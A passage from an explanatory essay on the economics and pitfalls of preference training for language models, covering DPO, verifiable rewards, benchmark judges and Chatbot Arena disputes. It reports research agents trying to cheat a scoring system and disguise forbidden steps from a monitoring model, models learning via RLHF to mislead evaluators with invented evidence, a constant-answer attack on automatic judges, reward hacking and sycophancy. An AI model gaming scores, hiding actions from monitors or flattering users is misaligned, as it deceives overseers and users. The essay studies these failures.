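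Labels from GPT-4 were also much cheaper than labels from people. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates that GPT-4 cost about $0.06 for each comparison of two summaries, while Google Cloud's annotation service would have charged about $0.67. The estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators and setting up the model. At those prices, one comparison for each of UltraFeedback's prompts would cost about $3,800 from GPT-4 and $43,000 from people, though longer answers would raise both figures.

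So a small team could match a large company's chatbot on these tests while spending very little. But Zephyr's developers depended on others' spending at every stage. Mistral had paid for pretraining, and OpenAI had paid to develop GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 wrote the dialogues for Zephyr's supervised fine-tuning, without which the model learned nothing useful from the preference data.

The comparison with Llama 2 also makes preference training look more effective than it was. Mistral's own fine-tuned version of the same base model already scored 6.84 on MT-Bench, almost the same as Llama 2, so the base model probably accounts for much of Zephyr's success. Zephyr's developers also trained it on GPT-4's preferences and then tested it on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, which both used GPT-4 as the judge. Zephyr was still much worse than the leading commercial models at mathematics and coding, and its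 developers left safety for later work.

#### Data, algorithm or reward model?

If money works by buying more data and larger models, each should bring a clear improvement. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* by changing one ingredient of preference training at a time. They started from Tülu 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters that had been through supervised fine-tuning, and scored each version by its average across 11 tests, where Tülu 2 began at 56.8.

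The choice of data mattered most. Average scores after DPO ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 preference datasets. Replacing DPO with PPO added 0.7 points on average over five datasets, and 1.2 points on the best one, UltraFeedback. Increasing the reward model from 13 billion to 70 billion parameters added another 0.6, mostly from gains on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Adding more mathematics and coding prompts lowered the average slightly, though prompts from GSM8K's training set raised the GSM8K score.

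More data was not necessarily better, and a developer would have gained more by choosing the right dataset than by buying more comparisons. Training on HelpSteer, a set of 9,270 human comparisons, gave an average score of 58.0, while Anthropic's set of 158,530, seventeen times as many, gave 58.1. Half a million comparisons from Stack Exchange gave 57.8. UltraFeedback, with 60,908 comparisons, scored higher than all three. Ivison and colleagues found that data worked better when people or models had scored qualities such as helpfulness separately instead of giving one overall verdict.

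The results also weaken the argument that money explains progress because Meta's reward models became more accurate with more data. When Ivison and colleagues trained reward models on more data or made them larger, they improved on direct tests, but only one of the three improved versions raised the finished model's average score. Their experiment was much smaller than Meta's and used public data, so Meta may have gained more from its spending.

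Free human judgements could even make a model less safe. Training on votes from Chatbot Arena lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with the 2023 votes and to 58.1 with the 2024 votes. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the site's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. The votes were cheap to collect and came from real users, but those users weren't asked to judge safety.

Meta had used PPO for Llama 2 but chose DPO for Llama 3 in 2024, even though it could afford either. This is good evidence that a rich company can adopt a cheap method from a university on its merits. DPO did not make preference training cheap for Meta, because it reduces the cost of learning from comparisons but not the cost of collecting them.

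### Automatic tests and written scoring guides

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, took DPO a step further. Their team at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, put Meta's Llama 3.1 base models through supervised fine-tuning and DPO, then added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which a program gives for correct answers. They published the data, the code and the scores after each stage, so outsiders can see what preference training contributed. These are the scores for the largest version, with 405 billion parameters:

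| Test | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (win rate, adjusted for length) | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| GSM8K (school problems) | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| IFEval (instructions a program can check) | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| Safety (average of six tests) | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| Average of all ten scores | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |

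DPO raised the overall average by 2.1 points, but nearly all of that came from AlpacaEval 2, in which a model judges which answer is better. Without that test, DPO's gain was 0.3 points, while the verifiable-rewards stage, which trained the model on checked answers, added 1.0. DPO also made the model worse at competition mathematics, but the verifiable-rewards stage more than made up the loss. Lambert and colleagues used training problems of the same kinds as MATH, GSM8K and IFEval in that stage, so some of its improvement came from practice for those tests.

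Most requests have no answer that a program can check. For these, developers can use a rubric, a written scoring guide that another model applies. If a user asks about chest pain, the rubric might give 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 2 for asking about other symptoms, and subtract 3 for recommending a drug without a warning. An answer that tells the user to call an ambulance but also recommends a drug without a warning would score 2 out of 7, and that score becomes the reward.

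A rubric takes a specialist's time to write, but a model can then apply it thousands of times. If a specialist earning $75 to $150 an hour spent an hour on one rubric, and a model used it to score 1,000 answers at an assumed cent each, every score would cost about 9 to 16 cents. Having the specialist compare two answers for half an hour would cost $38 to $75. But if the specialist leaves something important out of the rubric, training won't reward it, and the model may also misjudge whether an answer meets a criterion.

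#### Did money follow checkability?

Zhu and Kang tie the growing demand for human data to reinforcement learning, which they say needs verifiable answers as well as high-quality data. Surge's shift towards simulated environments, where a program can often check an AI agent's work, fits this account. But Surge's revenue had already passed $1 billion in 2024, when verifiable rewards were only beginning to spread. Money was already going into post-training, and some of it then moved towards tasks with good tests, though it is unclear how much.

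Money also created some of the checks, because companies increasingly pay specialists to write the problems, work out the answers and build the environments. High spending and fast progress in checkable fields therefore don't show whether companies spent more where checks already existed or whether their spending produced the checks.

Commercial demand is also hard to separate from checking, especially in coding, where customers pay well and a program can test the result. The two are easier to separate in mathematics. Few customers pay for solutions to school problems, yet the Tülu 3 team trained on them because the answers are easy to check. A company might still train on them for commercial reasons, if it hoped the reasoning would carry over to work that customers pay for.

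The reverse case is a company with money and customers but no good way to check the model's answers. Anthropic's work on judgement tasks in 2025 comes close, since money and demand were not enough to produce much progress. Jan Leike guessed that these tasks didn't benefit from reasoning. If he is right, the difficulty was with the method rather than the checking.

Developers still need preference data for qualities such as clarity and tone, and researchers keep trying to make it cheaper. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes a method that generates many candidate answers but has a judge label only those it selects. This takes more computing at the start but requires fewer labels. In the experiments, answers from a smaller but more varied set of models gave competitive results, so the computing could be reduced too.

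### Alignment research by AI agents

The fourth case comes closest to an experiment on the value of cheap checking. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents searched for training methods that would reduce ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy, hallucination, power seeking and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). The work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had described an earlier agent from the same programme that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak.

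For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method and wrote it up before seeing any result. A monitoring model then read the code and rejected it if it used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. If the code passed, the agent trained a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the model, and the agents shared their results before trying again.

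The score measures how much of the distance to a perfect result a method covers. On a test where the untrained model scores $b$ and the trained one scores $s$, with 1 as a perfect score, the fraction closed is

$$\frac{s-b}{1-b}$$

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap to 1. For each failure, Chen and colleagues combined the results of three to five tests with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score than an ordinary average when progress is uneven. Closing 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three tests gives 40%, where an ordinary average would give 57%. If any test shows no improvement, the combined score is zero.

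The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking), with 82% for deception. For every failure, the top method also improved results on a test that the agents had not been told about. The improvements held on models up to 4.7 times the size, and mostly held in Petri, a tool for the kind of automated auditing that Leike describes. Methods that agents developed against a single test did not generalise, so it was important to have several.

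Work on all ten failures had similar budgets and quick automatic scoring, so neither money nor the speed of checking explains why sycophancy improved so much less than reward hacking. The tests and the models differed, and some failures may be harder to fix.

The study also separates demand from the other two factors. Customers complain about hallucination, but few ask for an assistant that seeks less power. On the same 3-billion-parameter model, the agents closed 40% of the gap for hallucination and 41% for power seeking. This suggests that a failure few customers ask to have fixed can improve just as much when someone provides money and ratings. The result is compatible with the common-cause view, in which demand works by supplying both.

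#### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours, and the team then implemented their 30 ideas and scored them in the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents' best methods from several runs closed an average of 85% of the gap, against an average of 20% for the human ideas. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

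The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. The participants may not have been the strongest in the field, and researchers at leading companies might have had more time and better resources.

Those limits make the study weak evidence that AI agents are better researchers than people, but a more useful test of how much checking helps. The agents got feedback on every attempt, while the people got none. The agents needed hours of trial and error to beat the best human idea, so their first proposals were probably not much better than people's. Starting from a researcher's idea did not improve their results. A fair comparison that isolated the effect of checking would give people the same tests and let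 them iterate too.

Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, while the team paid its human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one person working eight hours. These figures leave out the processors used for training, the very large cost of developing Claude Opus 4.8, and the years other researchers spent building the public tests. As with Zephyr, the team could make progress cheaply because other people had already spent a great deal.

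#### What the scores could miss

The team rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but the check was loose, since a fall counted only if it exceeded roughly 11 to 13 points. The reported methods lowered the score for following checkable instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. If the methods had no real effect on this ability and the ten results were independent, the chance of all ten falling would be about one in a thousand. Some of the safety gains therefore probably came with a loss of usefulness that a company might not accept in a product.

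A monitor found that the agents tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly by rerunning an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score by chance. In other cases, agents built training data that imitated the tests or disguised a forbidden step to hide it from the reviewing model. None of these attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection might succeed, and the fewer resources each attempt takes, the more attempts an agent can make.

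In a further test, the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit of the ten failures. The released model, with its full training, had closed 72%. The winning method used about 2,400 training examples, whereas Tülu 3 used roughly 300,000 preference pairs. Anthropic calls the method about 15,000 times more efficient than its own procedure, but Sonnet 5 was optimising for the audit that supplied the final score, while Anthropic's usual training has to serve many other purposes.

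For failures with good tests, the study makes it hard to blame slow progress on a shortage of money or of experienced researchers' ideas. It can't show the same for failures too new or rare to have a test. Chen and colleagues also expect some failures to appear only after an agent has worked for days, so testing each attempted fix would take many long runs. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability because its feedback takes longer to arrive.

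## What preference win rates miss

Fast feedback speeds up research only while the score tracks the quality developers care about. Preference training can weaken that link, because the model learns whatever raises the score, including how to exploit the judges' habits and mistakes.

### Rising scores and falling quality

Stiennon and colleagues saw in 2020 that summaries got worse when over-optimised, but measuring the effect precisely takes a great many human comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human raters with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model picked the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and the researchers used most of those choices to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimised a language model against a proxy, as a developer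 would, and checked the gold score along the way.

They tried both best-of-n sampling, in which the proxy picks one of n answers, and reinforcement learning with PPO. In each case they measured the distance from the base policy as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score, counted from zero at the start, closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

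where the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the proxy. In best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is back at zero by $d = a/b$, twice as far out. The proxy score meanwhile grows roughly in proportion to $d$. If the formula held that far, the proxy score would have about doubled since the peak while the entire real gain had disappeared. Under reinforcement learning the gold score peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, and the model has to move much further from the base policy for the same gain.

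Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using runs with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. Predicting new results is better evidence for the formula than fitting a curve to results already known.

One of their prompts was a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score, 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100 answers, a description of a tornado had the highest proxy score, 0.90, but its gold score was −0.34. Among 30,000 answers, a remark about potholes had the highest proxy score. Its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's, so the "gold" standard is evidently fallible too.

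For the gold score to fall, the proxy must be systematically wrong about answers unlike those in its training data. Random error can't explain the decline. If the proxy score were the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, half of any gain in the proxy score would be real on average, so harder optimisation would still help. Gao and colleagues give length as an example of systematic error. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after longer answers have stopped being better.

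Larger proxies and more data both reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons helped, but training on the same ones four times didn't. The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and didn't raise the best gold score at a given distance, so it was less useful than its place in the standard recipe suggests. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

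Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons should help too. If the constants stay the same from round to round, splitting the training into $k$ rounds adds $b\,d\log k$ to the gold score. Five rounds, as in Meta's work on Llama 2, would add about $1.6\,b\,d$, and doubling that gain would take 25 rounds. Gao and colleagues did not test this extrapolation from the formula.

#### Later results on data and DPO

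Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much a developer gains from more comparisons. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score rose very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

Their theory treats the quality of each possible answer as a random draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A developer with $M$ comparisons has information about at most $2M$ answers, and the best of $2M$ draws is only so far above the average. The expected gain therefore cannot exceed

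$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows and $p$ is the share of answers that suit a given prompt. If $p$ is 1 and $K$ is large, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises this ceiling by only 21%. A large budget would then still buy progress, but at a steeply rising price. The formula also implies that developers should allow more divergence only as the logarithm of their data grows.

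A plain logarithm fitted the main results almost as well as this law (an $R^2$ of 0.990 against 0.992), so the experiments can't firmly distinguish the two. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the law with human preferences or by training a language model against the proxies.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO is prone to over-optimisation even though it has no separate reward model. They trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods at seven values of β. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the models moved away from the base policy, their win rates rose and then fell. With a small β, models often did best after only a quarter of the training data.

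The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these win rates, though a quadratic in $d$ did about as well. A DPO model's accuracy in ranking the preference pairs had little or no correlation with its win rate, so a team that watched only that accuracy would have missed the decline that the win rates showed. Fresh comparisons can therefore catch over-optimisation, provided that the judge doesn't share the training signal's faults.

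### Length, formatting and a constant answer

Judges often do share those faults. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reports that a reward model trained on Anthropic's public comparisons tended to score longer answers higher. Singhal and Xu (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone. In the three settings they studied, this reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over supervised fine-tuning, so much of the apparent benefit of learning from preferences on those tests could have come from longer answers.

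Some of the preference for length is reasonable. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often rate a thorough explanation with evidence above a brief, vague one, and that users sometimes ask for detail. The ideal correction would stop rewarding padding while still rewarding useful content.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced the best-known correction for answer length. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, the correction fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the prompt, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. The adjusted win rate is the regression's prediction for answers of equal length. For example, if a model's log-odds of winning are 0.8 and the regression attributes 0.6 of that to its longer answers, its raw win rate is 69% and its adjusted win rate is 55%.

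Adjusting for length raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98. Zephyr and Llama 2 got their 2023 win rates of over 90% on the older, unadjusted version, so part of those scores may reflect the length of their answers.

LMSYS (2024), which then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced a similar correction called "style control" that August. It adjusts the ratings for an answer's length, headers, bold text and lists. Neither correction separates padding from substance. If a model's answers are longer because they include warnings that users need, the adjustment may remove some of the credit for those warnings. Models can also exploit features other than length. When Rafailov and colleagues penalised length during DPO training, the models still over-optimised.

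The most extreme failure of automatic judges involved a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant answer to every prompt. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports that it achieved an 86.5% length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 51.4% for the largest Tülu 3 model. It also scored 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.34 for Zephyr.

The null model was a deliberate attack, obvious to anyone who read two of its answers, and it doesn't suggest that Tülu 3 or Zephyr got their scores the same way. But it shows that a high score from a model judge is weak evidence unless someone has also read the answers, especially when a developer gains publicity from the result.

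### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Human voters are harder to fool with a constant answer, but Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by their votes, had other problems. In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place, but it turned out to differ from the version the public could download. Willison (2025) quotes the operators' statement that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operators published the results of more than 2,000 of its contests and said they would add the released version to the leaderboard.

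*The Leaderboard Illusion*, published at the end of that month, analysed 2 million contests involving 243 models. Several of the researchers were from Cohere, which also competes on the leaderboard. The paper found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before the Llama 4 release. Google had tested 10, and academic laboratories none. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best score benefits from luck as well as quality.

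The researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to show the effect of luck. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. In both cases the confidence intervals overlapped.

Arena replied that anyone could test several variants, that the policy had been public since March 2024, and that helping developers find their best model was a good thing. It also disputed the size of the advantage. The researchers had reported a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one passage, but about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Arena said these numbers depended entirely on how much variation the researchers had assumed. It calculated that choosing the best of 50 tests with 3,000 votes would add about 11 points, and that the bias would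 disappear as new votes came in.

Arena's estimate is plausible if the variants are identical. With 3,000 votes in evenly matched contests, the standard error of a rating is about 6 points, and the luckiest of 50 identical models would be rated about 14 points too high. An 11-point lead corresponds to a win rate of only 51.6%. But companies test variants that differ, and the one voters like most may have the most appealing style. New votes won't remove that advantage, because it reflects a real preference among Arena's visitors. Whether it counts as a distortion depends on what the ranking is supposed to measure.

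#### Who gets the data

Companies also learn from the contests because they receive the visitors' prompts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) shared 29.7%. Arena objected that open models had 40.9% of the contests, not the 8.8% that Arena said the paper reported. Most of that disagreement is about definitions, since the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the open-weight ones brings the paper's total to about 39%.

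To estimate the effect of training on Arena data, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three data mixtures and tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena prompts with a model as judge. The win rate against Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were slightly lower with Arena data, at 64.4% and 65.9% respectively, compared with 66.5% without it. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses no human votes, so the result is not direct evidence about its leaderboard.

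The researchers interpret the gain as overfitting, helped by repeated prompts (7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January). It could also be ordinary product improvement, like the improvement OpenAI got from its customers' prompts. A model that trains on Arena prompts probably gets better for people like Arena's visitors, but the MMLU scores are no evidence that it gets better at anything else.

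#### The rules in 2026

The policy that Arena (2026) updated in April addresses the Llama 4 problem. A developer who wants a score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. The developer then has two weeks to make the model public. If the released model differs from the tested one, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

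Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still lets companies test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a model. The researchers had asked Arena to ban the withdrawal of scores and publish a limit on variants, such as three at a time. Arena instead marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model receives enough new votes after release. This addresses scores inflated by luck, but companies still gain an advantage from choosing the most likeable of many versions.

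Arena has also begun to replace some voters with reward models. According to its *Product Changelog*, since July 2026 it has offered rankings from models trained on millions of its users' preferences. These models are proxies like those Gao and colleagues studied, so they may become less reliable if developers optimise against them or similar models.

### Wrong answers that people approve

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the gold-model experiments leave out human raters' mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes people more likely to approve wrong answers, using tasks for which the researchers knew the correct answers.

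In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and collected verdicts on outputs from models before and after RLHF. They didn't tell the evaluators which model they were judging, and they paid them more for correct verdicts.

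The reading model was trained with two different rewards, one based on earlier human judgements of the same task and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because the evaluators tended to rely on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
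|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of the same task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After RLHF, the models' answers were hardly more likely to be correct, but people approved of them more. In the first case, the evaluators were less accurate than random guessing. They judged each answer separately instead of choosing between two, so these results are not win rates. Still, a developer who measured only approval would have counted all three runs as successes.

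The reading models' arguments for wrong answers had become more consistent, and their invented evidence more convincing. In one case, an evaluator cited a model's made-up statistics as a reason to agree with it. Incorrect programs became harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the earlier model's attempt passed 58.3% and had a mistake that was easier to find.

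The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs the models wrote after RLHF (558 seconds, up from 540) and still made more mistakes, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem was therefore what the reward measured, not reinforcement learning itself.

The evaluators had three minutes with passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words, which takes around 15 minutes to read. With more time they would presumably have caught more errors, but many of the people whose preferences train and rank language models are also in a hurry. The study covers two tasks and models of only 7 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in today's assistants is unknown. A more capable model might make fewer errors or produce more convincing arguments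 for them.

Replacing raters with automatic tests, as verifiable rewards do, helps only if the tests are thorough. In the programming experiment, the model learned to write programs that passed two simple tests without solving the problem.

### How far corrected win rates can be trusted

Win rates are still useful for ranking models. Length-controlled AlpacaEval, a cheap automatic test, has a rank correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena, so it puts models in nearly the same order as a very large number of human votes. Even *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which criticizes Arena, relied on ArenaHard for a quick comparison in its own experiment, because ArenaHard's results correlate with Arena's at 98.6%.

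These correlations are most reassuring when the models differ widely. A test can put 100 models in nearly the right order and still be wrong about which of the top two is better, which is often the comparison a developer needs. The correlations also come from models whose developers weren't attacking the judge. And agreement with Arena only shows that a test predicts what Arena's visitors prefer, not whether it catches errors they miss.

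A stronger defence is that researchers found many of these flaws because the checks were public and cheap. Anyone could run AlpacaEval, so outsiders could discover that length raised the score, correct for it and then find ways to exploit the corrected version. The critics of Chatbot Arena drew most of their 2 million contests from data that its operators had released. The operators now also publish changes to their methods. In October 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reported that it had replaced a rule that wrongly counted correct tests and empty searches as failed commands by AI agents. An expensive private test could have had equally serious faults for years without anyone outside the company knowing.

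This defence works less well for the failure that Wen and colleagues found, because more votes from the same kind of judges would only have confirmed the mistaken approval. They found the failure with only 150 hours of human work, less than 1% of the 20,000 hours of feedback behind OpenAI's first instruction-following models. But they needed questions with known answers to compare approval with correctness, and nobody has such answers for much of what people ask an assistant.

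## Why human approval rewards agreement

The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiments approved wrong answers because they missed the errors. People may also approve an answer because it agrees with them. Training on their approval can make an assistant sycophantic, meaning it endorses users' beliefs, actions or work more than is warranted. Training can turn even a slight preference for agreement among raters into a frequent behaviour in the assistant.

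### Sycophancy in the early assistants

In 2022 Perez and colleagues found that language models tended to give answers that matched views users had stated about themselves, and that larger models did this more. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the same tendency in more realistic tasks. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained with human feedback.

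The assistants praised an argument or a poem more when the user claimed to have written it or to like it. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often backed down. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A user's tentative wrong guess lowered accuracy by as much as 27% (for Llama 2). When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants repeated the error in their analysis, although they could name the right poet when asked.

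To find out whether raters had encouraged models to agree with users, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public comparisons on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. A logistic regression then predicted the rater's choice from these labels and was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. A single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though raters also favoured truthful answers.

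*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* also optimised answers against the reward model used to train Claude 2. Some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased, so knowing that raters liked agreement wasn't enough to predict how training would affect sycophancy.

### From a slight preference to a frequent behaviour

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimisation makes a behaviour more common. They start from the ideal outcome of RLHF, in which the trained model $\pi^*$ is the base policy with every answer reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. (They write the weight as $e^{\beta r}$, because their β is the inverse of the KL coefficient used here. Stronger optimisation means a larger β in their notation and a smaller one in this.)

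Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The average of $g$ under the trained model is the base policy's average of $g\,e^{r/\beta}$, divided by $Z(x)$, which is the base policy's average of $e^{r/\beta}$. Subtracting the base policy's own average of $g$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\ e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)}$$

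The formula means that a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it correlates positively with exponentiated reward among the base policy's answers. This applies equally to sycophancy, long answers and jokes.

Now suppose that the user has stated a false belief, and that each answer either agrees with it or corrects it. If $p$ is the share of the base policy's answers that agree, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average values of $e^{r/\beta}$ among agreeing and correcting answers, then

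$$\text{odds of agreeing after training} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

When optimisation is weak, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, so the share of agreeing answers changes by about $p(1-p)\,\Delta/\beta$, where $\Delta$ is the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of correcting ones. The share rises if $\Delta$ is positive and falls if it is negative.

The raters determine $\Delta$. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can raise one group's scores relative to the other's. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and the reward model has learned the raters' preferences perfectly, Shapira and colleagues prove that $\Delta$ equals the average, over all such pairs, of

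$$\log \frac{P(\text{agreeing answer preferred})}{P(\text{correcting answer preferred})}$$

A tilt towards agreement in these comparisons therefore becomes a tilt in the reward, and weak optimisation moves the model the same way.

#### A worked example

Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time, all agreeing answers get the same score, and all correcting answers get the same lower score. The gap between the scores is $\ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. With β = 0.2, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by $e^{\ln 1.5/0.2} = 1.5^5$, or about 7.6. If the base policy agreed with the false belief 30% of the time, training raises its odds of agreeing from 0.43 to 3.25, so the trained model agrees about 76% of the time.

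The table gives the trained model's rate of agreement for other preferences and other values of β, again starting from 30%.

| Raters prefer agreement | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 22% | 5% | 1% |
| 52% | 32% | 39% | 49% |
| 55% | 34% | 54% | 76% |
| 60% | 39% | 76% | 96% |

Detecting a preference of 52% takes thousands of comparisons, yet with β = 0.1 it would raise the rate of agreement from 30% to 49%. The 6 points that Sharma and colleagues found for the strongest features would raise the rate from 30% to 59% with β = 0.2.

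The size of the increase also depends on the starting rate. If the base policy agrees only 1% of the time, the same 60% preference with β = 0.2 raises the rate to about 7%, a rise of 6 points instead of 46. A model that assigns high probability to the correct answer whatever the user believes produces few sycophantic answers for training to amplify.

#### When the average misleads

Agreement can win most comparisons and still have a lower average score than correction. Suppose that 90% of the agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so fawning that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons, but the lopsided losses lower its average log-odds of winning to about −0.09, so the average score favours correction. Shapira and colleagues prove that such cases exist for any win rate below 100%.

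In this example, very weak optimisation would make the model slightly less sycophantic, but stronger optimisation, with β = 0.2, would raise its rate of agreement from 30% to about 75%. This is because strong optimisation discards the fawning answers and makes the more tactful agreeing ones more common. Conversely, if a few corrections have very high scores, strong optimisation can favour correction even though agreeing answers score higher on average. The difference in average scores reliably predicts whether training will increase agreement only when β is large compared with how much individual scores differ, and developers often train with β well below 1.

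The proof also assumes that the reward model reproduces the raters' preferences. When it doesn't, Shapira and colleagues can guarantee the direction only if the tilt is large compared with the model's errors. In the 60% example, if no preference is more lopsided than 90 to 10, the guarantee holds only if the reward model's predicted win rates are off by no more than about 3.6 percentage points on average. Few reward models are likely to be that accurate. With larger errors, the direction may still be right, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

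### Testing public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often three public reward models favour agreement. The models have about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and their developers trained them on human comparisons. The prompts were factual questions with added pressure from the user. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and hesitantly guesses that it can. In others, the user challenges a correct answer.

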